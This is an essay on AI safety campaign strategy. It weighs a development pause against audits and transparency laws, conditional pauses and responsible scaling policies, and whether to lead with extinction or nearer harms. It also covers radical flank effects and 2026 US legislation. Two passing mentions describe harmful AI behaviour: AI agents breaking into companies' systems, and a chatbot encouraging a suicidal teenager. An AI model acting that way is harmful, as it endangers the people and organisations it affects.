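Leicht proposes three steps instead of a pause. Governments would first require transparency, safety reports and whistleblower protection, and hire enough staff to use the information. They would then develop a closely supervised market for independent audits. Finally, they would write targeted rules for whatever problems the audits revealed. He thinks this could happen within months to years.

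The plan has a practical advantage. Karnofsky (2026) observes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that legislators find it much easier to require something AI developers already do than something none of them does. Several companies already publish safety reports and none has paused, so in the model *a* is high and *b* is low.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* objects that the plan doesn't specify what happens if an audit finds a system too dangerous to continue. The targeted rules in the third step could include an order to stop, but Leicht doesn't specify them. This is a disagreement about k. If the audits come with a power to halt development, or make legislators willing to grant one, the first two steps prepare for a pause, but if they only produce reports, their value is close to W.

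In April, Leicht also argued in *Seductive Salience* that once an issue becomes prominent, politicians treat it as part of their existing fights, and the details suffer. He would therefore keep rules that need precision, including those for the most advanced systems, out of public attention for as long as possible. He says it troubles him that this delays the public's say, but he would give elected officials until at least the next presidential election to work out a compromise.

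Grace does not think public involvement is very dangerous. Leicht's argument also has an internal difficulty. He tells AI companies to compromise now because populists will otherwise impose something worse, so a bargain struck quietly depends partly on the threat of a public campaign. That would make m positive, at least until the campaign became strong enough to take over the issue. However, Leicht denies that radicals are helping moderates in this case.

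By November 2026, Leicht had moved some way towards the other side. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still calls it a blunder to halt AI and resume later, but expects the US government to try to slow it down soon, with or without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a good method, he expects officials to shut a lab or ban new models. He wants advocates to prepare three kinds of "pacing":

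- limits on inputs such as computing power
- safety standards that developers must meet before going further
- limits on how much progress they may make at a time

The second kind is close to a conditional pause, so people on both sides now have reason to work on some of the same designs.

### Karnofsky on partial pauses

Holden Karnofsky's position doesn't fully match either side's. In 2023, when he worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built it soon using methods like current ones. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. His pause would cover advanced chip production and the search for better algorithms as well as larger training runs.

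But he doubted that campaigning would produce that pause, and he was unsure about the partial pauses it might produce instead. A ban only on large training runs would let companies keep improving chips and algorithms, so progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. A badly enforced ban might remove the most cautious people from AI development and leave it to less cautious ones.

He gave two examples, both with low confidence. He thought an American law against training runs larger than existing ones would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even with weak enforcement at first and no sign of an international agreement. Such a law would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if it was poorly enforced and the next president was likely to overturn it.

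Karnofsky and Leicht disagree about almost the same policy. Karnofsky hoped that other countries would follow an American pause, while Leicht expects them to take advantage of it. No country has tried one, so there is no direct evidence. Karnofsky's distinction is still useful to campaigners because it suggests that the breadth of public support and the durability of the law matter as much as its wording. A pause that passes narrowly on one party's votes might do more harm than good.

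Karnofsky also has a personal stake. He is married to Anthropic's president, and he joined the company full-time in January 2025.

### Pausing only when a test fails

In 2023, Karnofsky preferred to build agreement around conditional pauses, which people could support without sharing his estimate of the risk. An AI safety researcher made the fullest case for them in an online debate that year. The researcher proposed that regulators make a company stop once its model reached a set level of ability, such as completing 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and operate independently, with 80% reliability. The company could continue only after showing that it had dealt with the risk.

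Pausing later would let safety researchers study more capable models. It might also produce a longer pause, because evidence of danger should grow over time and strengthen the will to stop. A conditional pause is also easier to enact, since nobody has to stop anything they are already doing. The researcher conceded that an immediate pause is simpler to explain, harder to game and less likely to start too late.

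AI companies have since tried something similar with responsible scaling policies, which Karnofsky helped devise. In these, they state what safeguards they would need before going beyond certain levels of capability. Many people understood Anthropic's policy as a promise to pause if it lacked the safeguards, even if competitors did not pause. Anthropic dropped that implied promise in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change as abandoning a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who led the revision, replies that the policy always allowed for changes if competitors did not make similar commitments, but accepts that Anthropic gave people the wrong impression.

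Karnofsky gives two reasons that matter for any conditional pause. The first is what he calls the "grey zone". In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that one of its models posed little risk. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused as soon as it could not rule out danger would stop long before it could convince anyone else of the danger, and Karnofsky expects it would look deluded while its competitors carried on.

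The second reason is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that crossing one would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but says he felt the pressure.

People still disagree about whether a company should ever stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes the idea that worried employees of AI companies should quit and raise the alarm. He wants to leave room for a plan in which the more careful companies race ahead and use their lead to work on safety. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan is in practice the same as openly racing for dominance, since both assume that the good side must get there first.

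A law would solve part of the problem by binding competitors too, at least within one country, and independent testers would have less reason than the company to overlook a crossed threshold. But the evidence could still be inconclusive, and anyone drafting a conditional pause has to decide what happens then. The pause may never begin if regulators must prove that the risk is high, whereas requiring developers to prove that it is low may trigger the pause almost at once and provoke nearly as much opposition as an immediate one. Some of the broad support for conditional pauses probably depends on leaving this question open.

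### Splitting the work between groups

The model compares single units of effort, but each additional unit usually achieves less than the last. If the weak law is ahead by 0.20 to 0.15, and each further unit of effort on it is worth 10% less than the one before, the fourth unit is worth about 0.146 and would do more good in the pause campaign. Even funders who are confident that k is high should therefore support some work on a pause, unless they think the campaign damages the smaller laws or would produce the wrong kind of pause.

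Dickens thinks that for someone already working in policy, the choice between a pause and smaller laws probably depends more on their own situation than on which kind of law is better in general. A former Senate aide, for example, may be able to improve an audit bill in a week but not be good at organising a march.

Both kinds of group can also choose their projects with the other's objections in mind. Groups working on smaller laws can favor those that a pause would need anyway, such as chip tracking and independent testing with a legal power to stop development, over another requirement to publish a safety framework. Pause campaigners can put the international conditions into the bill from the start and decide in advance whether they would oppose a version without them.

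## Choosing between extinction and nearer harms as the message

A pause campaigner eventually has to explain the danger of extinction but doesn't have to open with it, and a supporter of an audit bill may never need to mention it. Campaigners disagree about which danger to emphasize. Since 2024, researchers have run several experiments relevant to this choice.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

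In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper responding to them, quotes their conclusion: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the extinction story a ghost story that was hijacking attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention.

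The complaint assumes that people have a limited capacity to worry about AI. That is plausible, but hearing that AI might kill everyone could also make someone more suspicious of everything else it does.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3. Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

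Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few results would probably look statistically significant by chance. The adjusted P-values allow for this, and those below 0.05 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

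| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
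| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven estimates for immediate harms is negative, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 that just misses statistical significance. Study 3, which was larger, found a small rise. The simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so a distraction effect may exist, but it would be too small for a campaigner to worry about. Hoes announced the paper with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom", so the authors' sympathies are unlikely to explain the result.

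In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings for capability and likelihood support this, but people rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same, so the gap seems to come mostly from doubt that extinction will happen. To close the gap, campaigners probably need better evidence that the danger is real rather than a more frightening description of it.

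The experiments can't show how extinction warnings affect funding and legislation. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, now thinks it was wrong about both individual opinion and the coalitions that influence policy. The evidence on policy is more limited but mostly supports him. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. The best example in favour of the distraction argument is the Bletchley Park summit, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The British organisers explained that other international processes were already handling present harms.

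This evidence is reassuring for people who talk about extinction, but those who plan to lead with jobs or children need to know whether talking about near harms makes people worry less about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had a group read about immediate harms, which could help answer this, but their article gives effect sizes only for the existential headlines. They also measured whether people would sign a petition, which matters because worried people may not act, but the article discusses only the ratings.

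### The Seismic message test

Trippenbach and colleagues looked for the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Seismic ran the test with Blue State, a campaign agency, on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 American respondents answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so a typical respondent saw each message about three times.

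This method is called best/worst scaling, or MaxDiff. Suppose 100 people see the same four messages, and each message's score is the number who pick it as best minus the number who pick it as worst.

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 |
| Weapons | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

The method forces people to choose, so they can't rate everything as very important. But the scores always add up to zero, so some message has to come last even if all four are excellent. If 30% of people were ready to sign a petition after the jobs message, the table would look the same whether 28% or 3% were ready to sign after the extinction message.

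In the test, messages about jobs ranked first. Messages about children ranked second, and their scores varied least. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was also last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme had only three messages, so a single one could shift its average a lot. Mental health scored badly mainly because of a line about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme's average would have been about zero. Better-written extinction messages might also have scored higher. Trippenbach and colleagues were not neutral, because they also argue on psychological grounds that an extinction message may not be viable. However, they found that theme mattered more than presentation, and three weak messages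 seem unlikely to explain why extinction came last in so many groups.

They give three psychological reasons for the result. People avoid reminders of death and become defensive when they can't. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapid AI progress feels unrealistic. And they find it hard to engage with a danger that has no connection to their own lives. (The test didn't try to separate these reasons.)

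The paper raises a good objection to its own account. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, frightened a huge audience and influenced policy, even though the catastrophe it showed had never happened. The paper answers that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If that explains the film's effect, extinction is a poor message only while people have nothing to compare it with. Since the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into companies' systems, campaigners have had a comparison to offer, though a much weaker one than Hiroshima.

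The middling score for weapons also suggests that people will listen to a warning about mass death if they can picture how it would happen. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study that supports this. The study's most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only story set in a hypothetical future rather than taken from the news. A campaigner who still wants to talk about catastrophe could at least describe one victim and how that person would be harmed.

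### Social Change Lab's trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, complained in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that campaigns against particular AI harms "remain disparate and localized" and had not grown into anything like the climate movement. It then sought funding on the site Manifund for experiments on which harms would make people act. It proposed to study eight groups in each country and to measure real actions, such as signing a petition, as well as stated intentions.

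The March 2026 trial covered 3,467 British adults. Social Change Lab registered its plan in advance, had participants read about different AI harms, and measured their willingness to act. A technology founder who wants campaigners to lead with concrete harms summarised the results in a forum post. On an index of mobilisation, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

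The post doesn't explain how the index works or how many people signed in each group, and its headline comparison depends on both. An index whose top score is exactly 100 has probably been rescaled. Suppose that 23% of people would sign without reading about any harm, 24% after reading about extinction and 30% after reading about the environment. If the index measures gains over the 23%, extinction's gain of one point is a seventh of the environment's gain of seven, which gives a score of 14. But if the index compares the signing rates directly, 14 could mean that 5% signed after reading about extinction and 35% after reading about the environment. A campaigner could ignore a gap of six percentage points, but not one of 30.

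The order of harms in the middle of the index may also be unreliable. If the trial kept the eight groups from the proposal, each had about 430 people. With about a quarter of them signing, two groups could differ by nearly six percentage points through chance alone.

How much people worry about a harm also seems to be a poor predictor of whether they act on it. *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), from The Contentious Politics of AI Network, reports that Social Change Lab found AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern. The network inferred that warfare was also the most likely cause of protest, but the environment came first on the mobilisation index. People can oppose a nearby data centre at a planning meeting, but few have an obvious way to stop an autonomous weapon.

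Job losses ranked first in the Seismic test but scored only 58 in Britain. The two countries may differ, but best/worst choices may also have overstated what a jobs message can achieve. Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of them as a political matter, and often felt it was up to them to retrain. The British trial did not test messages about children and AI companions, so the case for leading with children rests mainly on the Seismic test.

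Extinction came last in both studies, though they differed in method and country. This is reasonably good evidence that extinction is a weak opening message for the general public, at least on first hearing. The studies provide much less support for any particular replacement.

### From one reading to a campaign

People in these experiments read a few lines and answered immediately. A campaign's audience hears the message repeatedly, often from friends, and the news may confirm it or make it look silly. Repetition could reduce the disbelief that Hoes and Gilardi found, or it could make people tired of the subject.

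The news can change the results too. Early in 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing sexualised images of real people, including children. In the week the scandal peaked, Social Change Lab noticed a surge of anger about child safety in people's written answers. All three studies were finished before September 2026, when Anthropic researchers warned that AI might kill everyone, their chief executive called for a slowdown, and the heads of several competing companies supported him. Those events could similarly have changed how people respond to warnings about extinction.

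After those warnings, the petition site Care2 launched *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, which asks Congress for binding safety legislation, and 29,455 people signed. This shows that a headline about extinction can now attract signatures, but not that it attracts more than another headline would. The text also mentioned cyberattacks and industry self-regulation, and there was no comparison group. A site of that size could easily test the effect of the headline by showing different ones to randomly chosen visitors.

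Averages can also mislead a movement that depends on a few committed people. Suppose a message about children persuades 30 of every 1,000 people to sign a petition and 1 to volunteer, while a message about extinction persuades 10 to sign and 3 to volunteer. A group that needs signatures to impress a senator should use the first message, but a group that needs organisers should use the second. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community, themselves included, to act. They think such people are unusual and may well be right, but PauseAI doesn't need its recruits to be typical of the public.

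Other people will not join a campaign about extinction. One reader who responded to the forum post thought the arguments for extinction risk were wrong and would not join a movement about it, partly because, in their view, such talk helps companies advertise their products. They would join one about harms that are already visible.

### Whether pressure over a near harm reaches extinction risk

The more serious objection to leading with near harms is that the campaign may succeed without reducing extinction risk. Companies can fix many near harms without slowing the development of more powerful systems. After lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, Character.AI, the largest provider of AI companions, barred under-18s from open-ended chat. When people complained about electricity bills, Anthropic promised to cover the extra energy costs of its data centres, and The Contentious Politics of AI Network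 reports that most of the big technology companies then signed a similar pledge. Such fixes may be good in themselves, but each removes a reason for public anger.

Laws can be just as narrow. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, regulates companion chatbots but does nothing about loss of control, and the legislature needed a separate bill, SB 53, to address catastrophic risk. One commenter on the distraction debate fears that people who see a short-term harm as the real problem will look for clever fixes to it. They may then be content for development to continue as long as the next model doesn't have that fault.

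Supporters of the near-harm approach reply that a narrow harm can lead to a much broader law, and their main example is Britain's Online Safety Act. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father campaigned about the role of platforms such as Instagram, and in 2022 a coroner found that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death. People had tended to treat children's internet use as a matter for families, but more of them began to blame companies' product design.

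The Act Parliament passed in 2023 covers much more than self-harm. It requires platforms to assess the risks of their services, deal with many kinds of illegal content, and protect children, in some cases by checking users' ages. Ofcom, the regulator, can demand information and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ministers can add new priority offences without passing another Act. More than half a million people signed a petition for repeal, but the government has kept extending the law. After the Grok scandal, it announced that the Act would cover AI chatbots and that platforms would have 48 hours to remove abusive content once somebody identified it.

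This is a good example of a law that expanded beyond the case that prompted it and survived strong opposition, but it is weaker evidence that pressure over children can lead to rules on extinction risk. Every extension so far has dealt with what people see online or what others do to them there. A dangerous AI system could do damage inside the company that built it before the public had used it, and Ofcom has no power under the Act to stop that company from training a more capable system.

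The tools for regulating platforms could carry over to AI. Mandatory risk assessments, a regulator with expert staff, and fines large enough to change companies' behavior are close to what supporters of AI audit bills want. A government that already has these for platforms might find it easier to create them for AI developers, but somebody would still have to persuade it that loss of control was a real danger.

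Legislators' attention may also carry over from nearer harms to the risks of advanced AI. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced both a bill to ban AI companions for minors and the federal testing bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Concern for children may have made them more willing to listen to warnings about advanced AI. But they may equally have distrusted AI companies from the start, in which case a campaign about children might not have the same effect on other senators.

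### What to lead with

Leading with extinction makes most sense when the campaigner has time to explain it, as ControlAI does with lawmakers. A private briefing allows for questions, and a legislator may care more about preparing for a disaster than about having a personal connection to it. But much of the public will probably stop listening to a message that opens with extinction before hearing the argument.

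Campaigners can instead begin with a near harm and connect it to extinction, as long as the connection is true and easy to follow. For example, a company that can't reliably stop its chatbot from encouraging a suicidal teenager has not learned to control its product, and it is building more powerful ones. The policy campaigners demand should address both dangers. An age limit would protect the teenager but do nothing about the more powerful systems, while independent testing before release, with a regulator who can block the release, could help with both. If campaigners mention extinction only after people have joined, some will feel deceived, so the first leaflet should mention it, even if not in the headline.

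PauseAI's British branch tried a version of this in February 2026, when it marched through London with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, around 300 people came, in equal numbers from the two groups. In PauseAI's (2026) statement, a Pull the Plug spokesperson complained that politicians were giving AI the power to hurt children and that "we didn't get any say in it". Someone worried about superintelligence can share this complaint about lack of control without changing the subject. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) uses the same idea of keeping humans in charge of AI. PauseAI and ControlAI endorsed it, as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Seismic Foundation.

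A campaign can also vary its opening by audience. In the Seismic test, people aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, those aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, and Trump voters were among the few who responded well to messages about weapons of mass destruction. That last result could be particularly useful for discussing catastrophe with conservatives without starting from superintelligence. But leaflets and emails reach people they weren't written for, so a group that tells parents it wants safer chatbots and tells donors it wants to stop AI development will eventually have to explain itself to both. It can avoid this by changing only the opening and keeping the same demand for everyone.

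None of the three studies tested a message that connected a near harm to extinction, and none measured support for a pause specifically. A campaign group with a large mailing list could do both by randomly sending each member one of three emails: one about extinction, one about harm to children, or one that connects the two. Each email would ask the member to sign the same petition for a pause. If around 2% of people usually sign, the group would need to send each email to about 3,800 people to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 3%. It could then invite everyone who signed to a meeting three months later and count how many came from each group.

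## Who should ask for a pause and who for smaller steps

A movement can pursue both a pause and smaller steps by having different organisations ask for each. Groups such as PauseAI use marches and petitions to press for a pause, which most legislators won't yet support. Groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation work within the legislative process, commenting on drafts and bargaining over clauses. Animal advocates already divide the work like this. The Humane League has campaigned against the meat producer Tyson Foods, while the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, has welcomed Tyson's investment in the field.

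Whether it helps to have some groups ask for a pause while others ask for smaller steps depends on the radical flank effect, which is how a movement's radicals change support for its moderates. An audit bill may look mild to a senator who has just heard a demand to halt the whole industry. Over time, debate about a pause could widen the Overton window until licensing no longer seems extreme. Companies may also settle with moderates to avoid the stricter rules that radicals want. But people may judge the whole movement by its most extreme members, and opponents have good reason to encourage this.

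The term comes from Haines's 1984 study of the American civil rights movement. He found that white donors gave more to moderate groups such as the NAACP when more radical black organisations were active, according to Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*. It is hard to separate cause from effect in historical records like these, because a group may turn to radical tactics when its moderate rivals are already winning.

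### Radical tactics and radical demands

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg avoided this problem in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), which reports two online experiments on 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group, whose demand and tactics varied at random, and then about a second, moderate group, whose description stayed the same.

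In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all use of animals for food. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

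The table shows average support for the moderate group. The two experiments used different scales.

| What participants had read about the first group | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful tactics, moderate demand | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Peaceful tactics, radical demand | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demand | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical demand | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates in both experiments by about a seventh of a standard deviation, a small effect. If one person had read about radical tactics and another about peaceful ones, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54% of the time. Radical demands had no statistically significant effect on support. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders learn more from what a group does than from its mission statement.

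PauseAI makes a radical demand and uses mostly peaceful tactics, which puts it in the second row. In both experiments, support was slightly higher in that row than in the first, but chance could easily explain either difference. A rough pooling of the two experiments, assuming groups of equal size, gives a gain of 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.2. So the experiments don't show that a radical demand made peacefully helps moderates, but they give no sign that it hurts them.

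In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand cut the radical group's own support from 4.46 to 2.53, a bigger drop than radical tactics caused.

The design also favoured the moderates. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which sharpens the contrast. Someone lobbying against an audit bill would say that the two groups were really the same people, but participants heard no such claim.

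### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the same effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, climbed gantries over the M25 motorway around London and disrupted traffic for a week. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the pollster YouGov survey 1,741 people three days before the protests began. YouGov surveyed 1,415 of them again in the week or so after the protests ended.

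Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and to identify with it more (p = 0.004).

The COP27 climate summit took place at the same time, so people who followed the news closely may have heard more about climate issues in general. Social Change Lab replies that the summit should also have raised support for climate policies, but awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth and not with support for those policies. This is a reasonable answer, though people who noticed the protests may still have differed in other ways from people who didn't.

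Even if greater awareness of Just Stop Oil increased support for Friends of the Earth, the effect was small. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.02 points, about a third of the total rise in support. On that basis, greater awareness raised support by less than one percentage point.

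The result on policies matters more to someone trying to pass a law. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with slightly lower support for climate policies, although chance could explain this. There were also hints of polarisation, as people who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to become more favourable to the policies, while others tended to become less favourable. Simpson's experiments also found no change in support for climate policy. On this evidence, radicals can make people like a moderate organisation somewhat more, but that may not increase support for its bill.

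Other research roughly fits this. Jarren Nylund and colleagues in Australia found that disruptive protests can turn people against the activists, but found no evidence of harm to the wider movement, as reported in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two experiments with 940 people in Britain and the United States.

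### What carries over to AI

The best-supported finding concerns disruptive and violent tactics, which PauseAI mostly doesn't use. Its marches resemble the peaceful condition in Simpson's experiments. An advocate who expects audit bills to become popular by comparison with PauseAI is therefore relying on its demand for a pause, and the evidence that demands have this effect is much weaker.

The public may not find a demand for a pause radical. Most voters said in 2026 polls that they would support pausing advanced AI, whereas few Americans want to ban meat. A pause still looked extreme to most members of Congress for much of the year, so any contrast with smaller steps probably works better on legislators than on voters. Nobody has run these experiments on legislators or their staff.

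People also have to be able to tell the groups apart. By the end of the M25 protests, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth is decades old. Few Americans could name an AI safety group, let alone explain how PauseAI differs from Encode. Social Change Lab thought the effect might work best in large movements with a clear distinction between radicals and moderates.

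### The data-centre moratorium bill

In March 2026, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez gave Congress a radical demand to react to by proposing a moratorium on AI data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading them until Congress met a long list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the profits, and new data centres would have to create union jobs without raising electricity bills or harming the environment. The bill covers any site used for AI at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI hardware needs.

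The bill's findings cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and quote two of the Future of Life Institute's statements. The sponsors call the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026). But companies could keep training more capable models in their existing data centres. The approval rule applies to products before release, so it might not cover a dangerous system that a company used only internally. The Secretary of Energy would have to report every quarter on each site's water use, noise and wages, but not on what anyone was training there. Leicht warned that bargaining would strip the safety provisions from a pause, but these gaps were already in the first draft.

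The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to the Associated Press in PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Its value to the movement therefore depended mostly on how it affected other politicians.

Leicht argued a week later that it would hurt them. Radicals help moderates only if some moderates share their goals but prefer gentler means, and he saw none. Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the whole premise within hours, with phrases like "idiocy" and "China First". He expected others to do the same, because condemning the moratorium was the easiest way to show that their own AI proposals were not hostile to technology. If moderates did borrow anything from the radicals, he thought it would be the popular language about jobs.

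The early evidence supports him. Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal* (2026) also reported Fetterman's opposition. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, had used the contrast before the bill existed. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), he called Sanders's call for a moratorium an urge to be resisted, then turned to what Democrats should do instead. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that by late September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

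However, a moderate who denounces the radicals isn't necessarily bad for AI safety. In the contrast effect, moderates gain because they look different from the radicals. Whether that helps AI safety depends on whether they then propose something useful. Center for Data Innovation's *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* (2026) attacks the bill by arguing that a policy truly about safety would focus on model evaluations, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and transparency. Incremental advocates want something similar and can quote the paper, though it offers these measures as an argument against the bill, which is far from lobbying for them.

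By December, Whitesides and the other founders of the new House caucus on AI safety had rejected a ban but proposed guardrails against the most serious risks. They are much like the friendly moderates Leicht could not find in March. In *The Senate is sleepwalking into AI*, McMorrow, another Democrat, also proposes smaller steps: independent testing, mandatory incident reports and a national AI laboratory.

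The greatest change came from Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan. Leicht had used her as an example of a moderate whose proposal had nothing in common with Sanders's, which was true at the time. Her bill dealt only with the military. It would have stopped the Department of Defense from using AI to kill without human authorisation, spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons (Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use*, 2026). She was still promoting it in a June interview with Schneider (*Sen. Slotkin*, 2026).

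On 6 December, Senator Elissa Slotkin called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, new data centres and sales of powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She also proposed a joint committee of Congress on AI safety, modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Her plan includes an AI Bill of Rights (McNamara, 2026, *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*). Her proposed pause on advanced models goes further than the March bill, which would not have stopped anyone from training one.

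This counts against Leicht's view that moderates would stay away from a pause. It doesn't show that the bill persuaded her, because other events in the eight months between the two could also have influenced her. In September, Anthropic researchers warned that AI could kill everyone, and Washington Examiner's *El Sayed cites Anthropic researchers' existential warning in call for AI pause* reports that the Democratic nominee for the other Senate seat in Slotkin's state responded by demanding a pause. By then, Sanders had gone beyond the moratorium with a bill that would ban superintelligence and, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, create a Cabinet-level department for AI. Data centres were also an issue in the midterms that followed.

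Slotkin's reasons also differ from those in the March bill. She talks about national security and nuclear power, while Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez talked about billionaires, workers and electricity bills. The bill may have made the word "moratorium" easier for her to use, but she might have reached the same position without it. Interviews with her staff about which arguments she heard, and when, would be better evidence than the order of events.

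### The costs of association

Leicht's objection to popular campaigns predates the moratorium bill. Shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, he argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that AI safety had two political assets: the respect of experts and public support that nobody had organised. He thought a movement would endanger both.

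Few people outside AI safety know its arguments, so a visible protest could define the whole field for them. Shared funders would make it easy for opponents to connect a respectable policy group with the protesters. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when people see the two as clearly separate, but he doubts that AI safety groups could achieve that separation when the same community deliberately created the protest movement.

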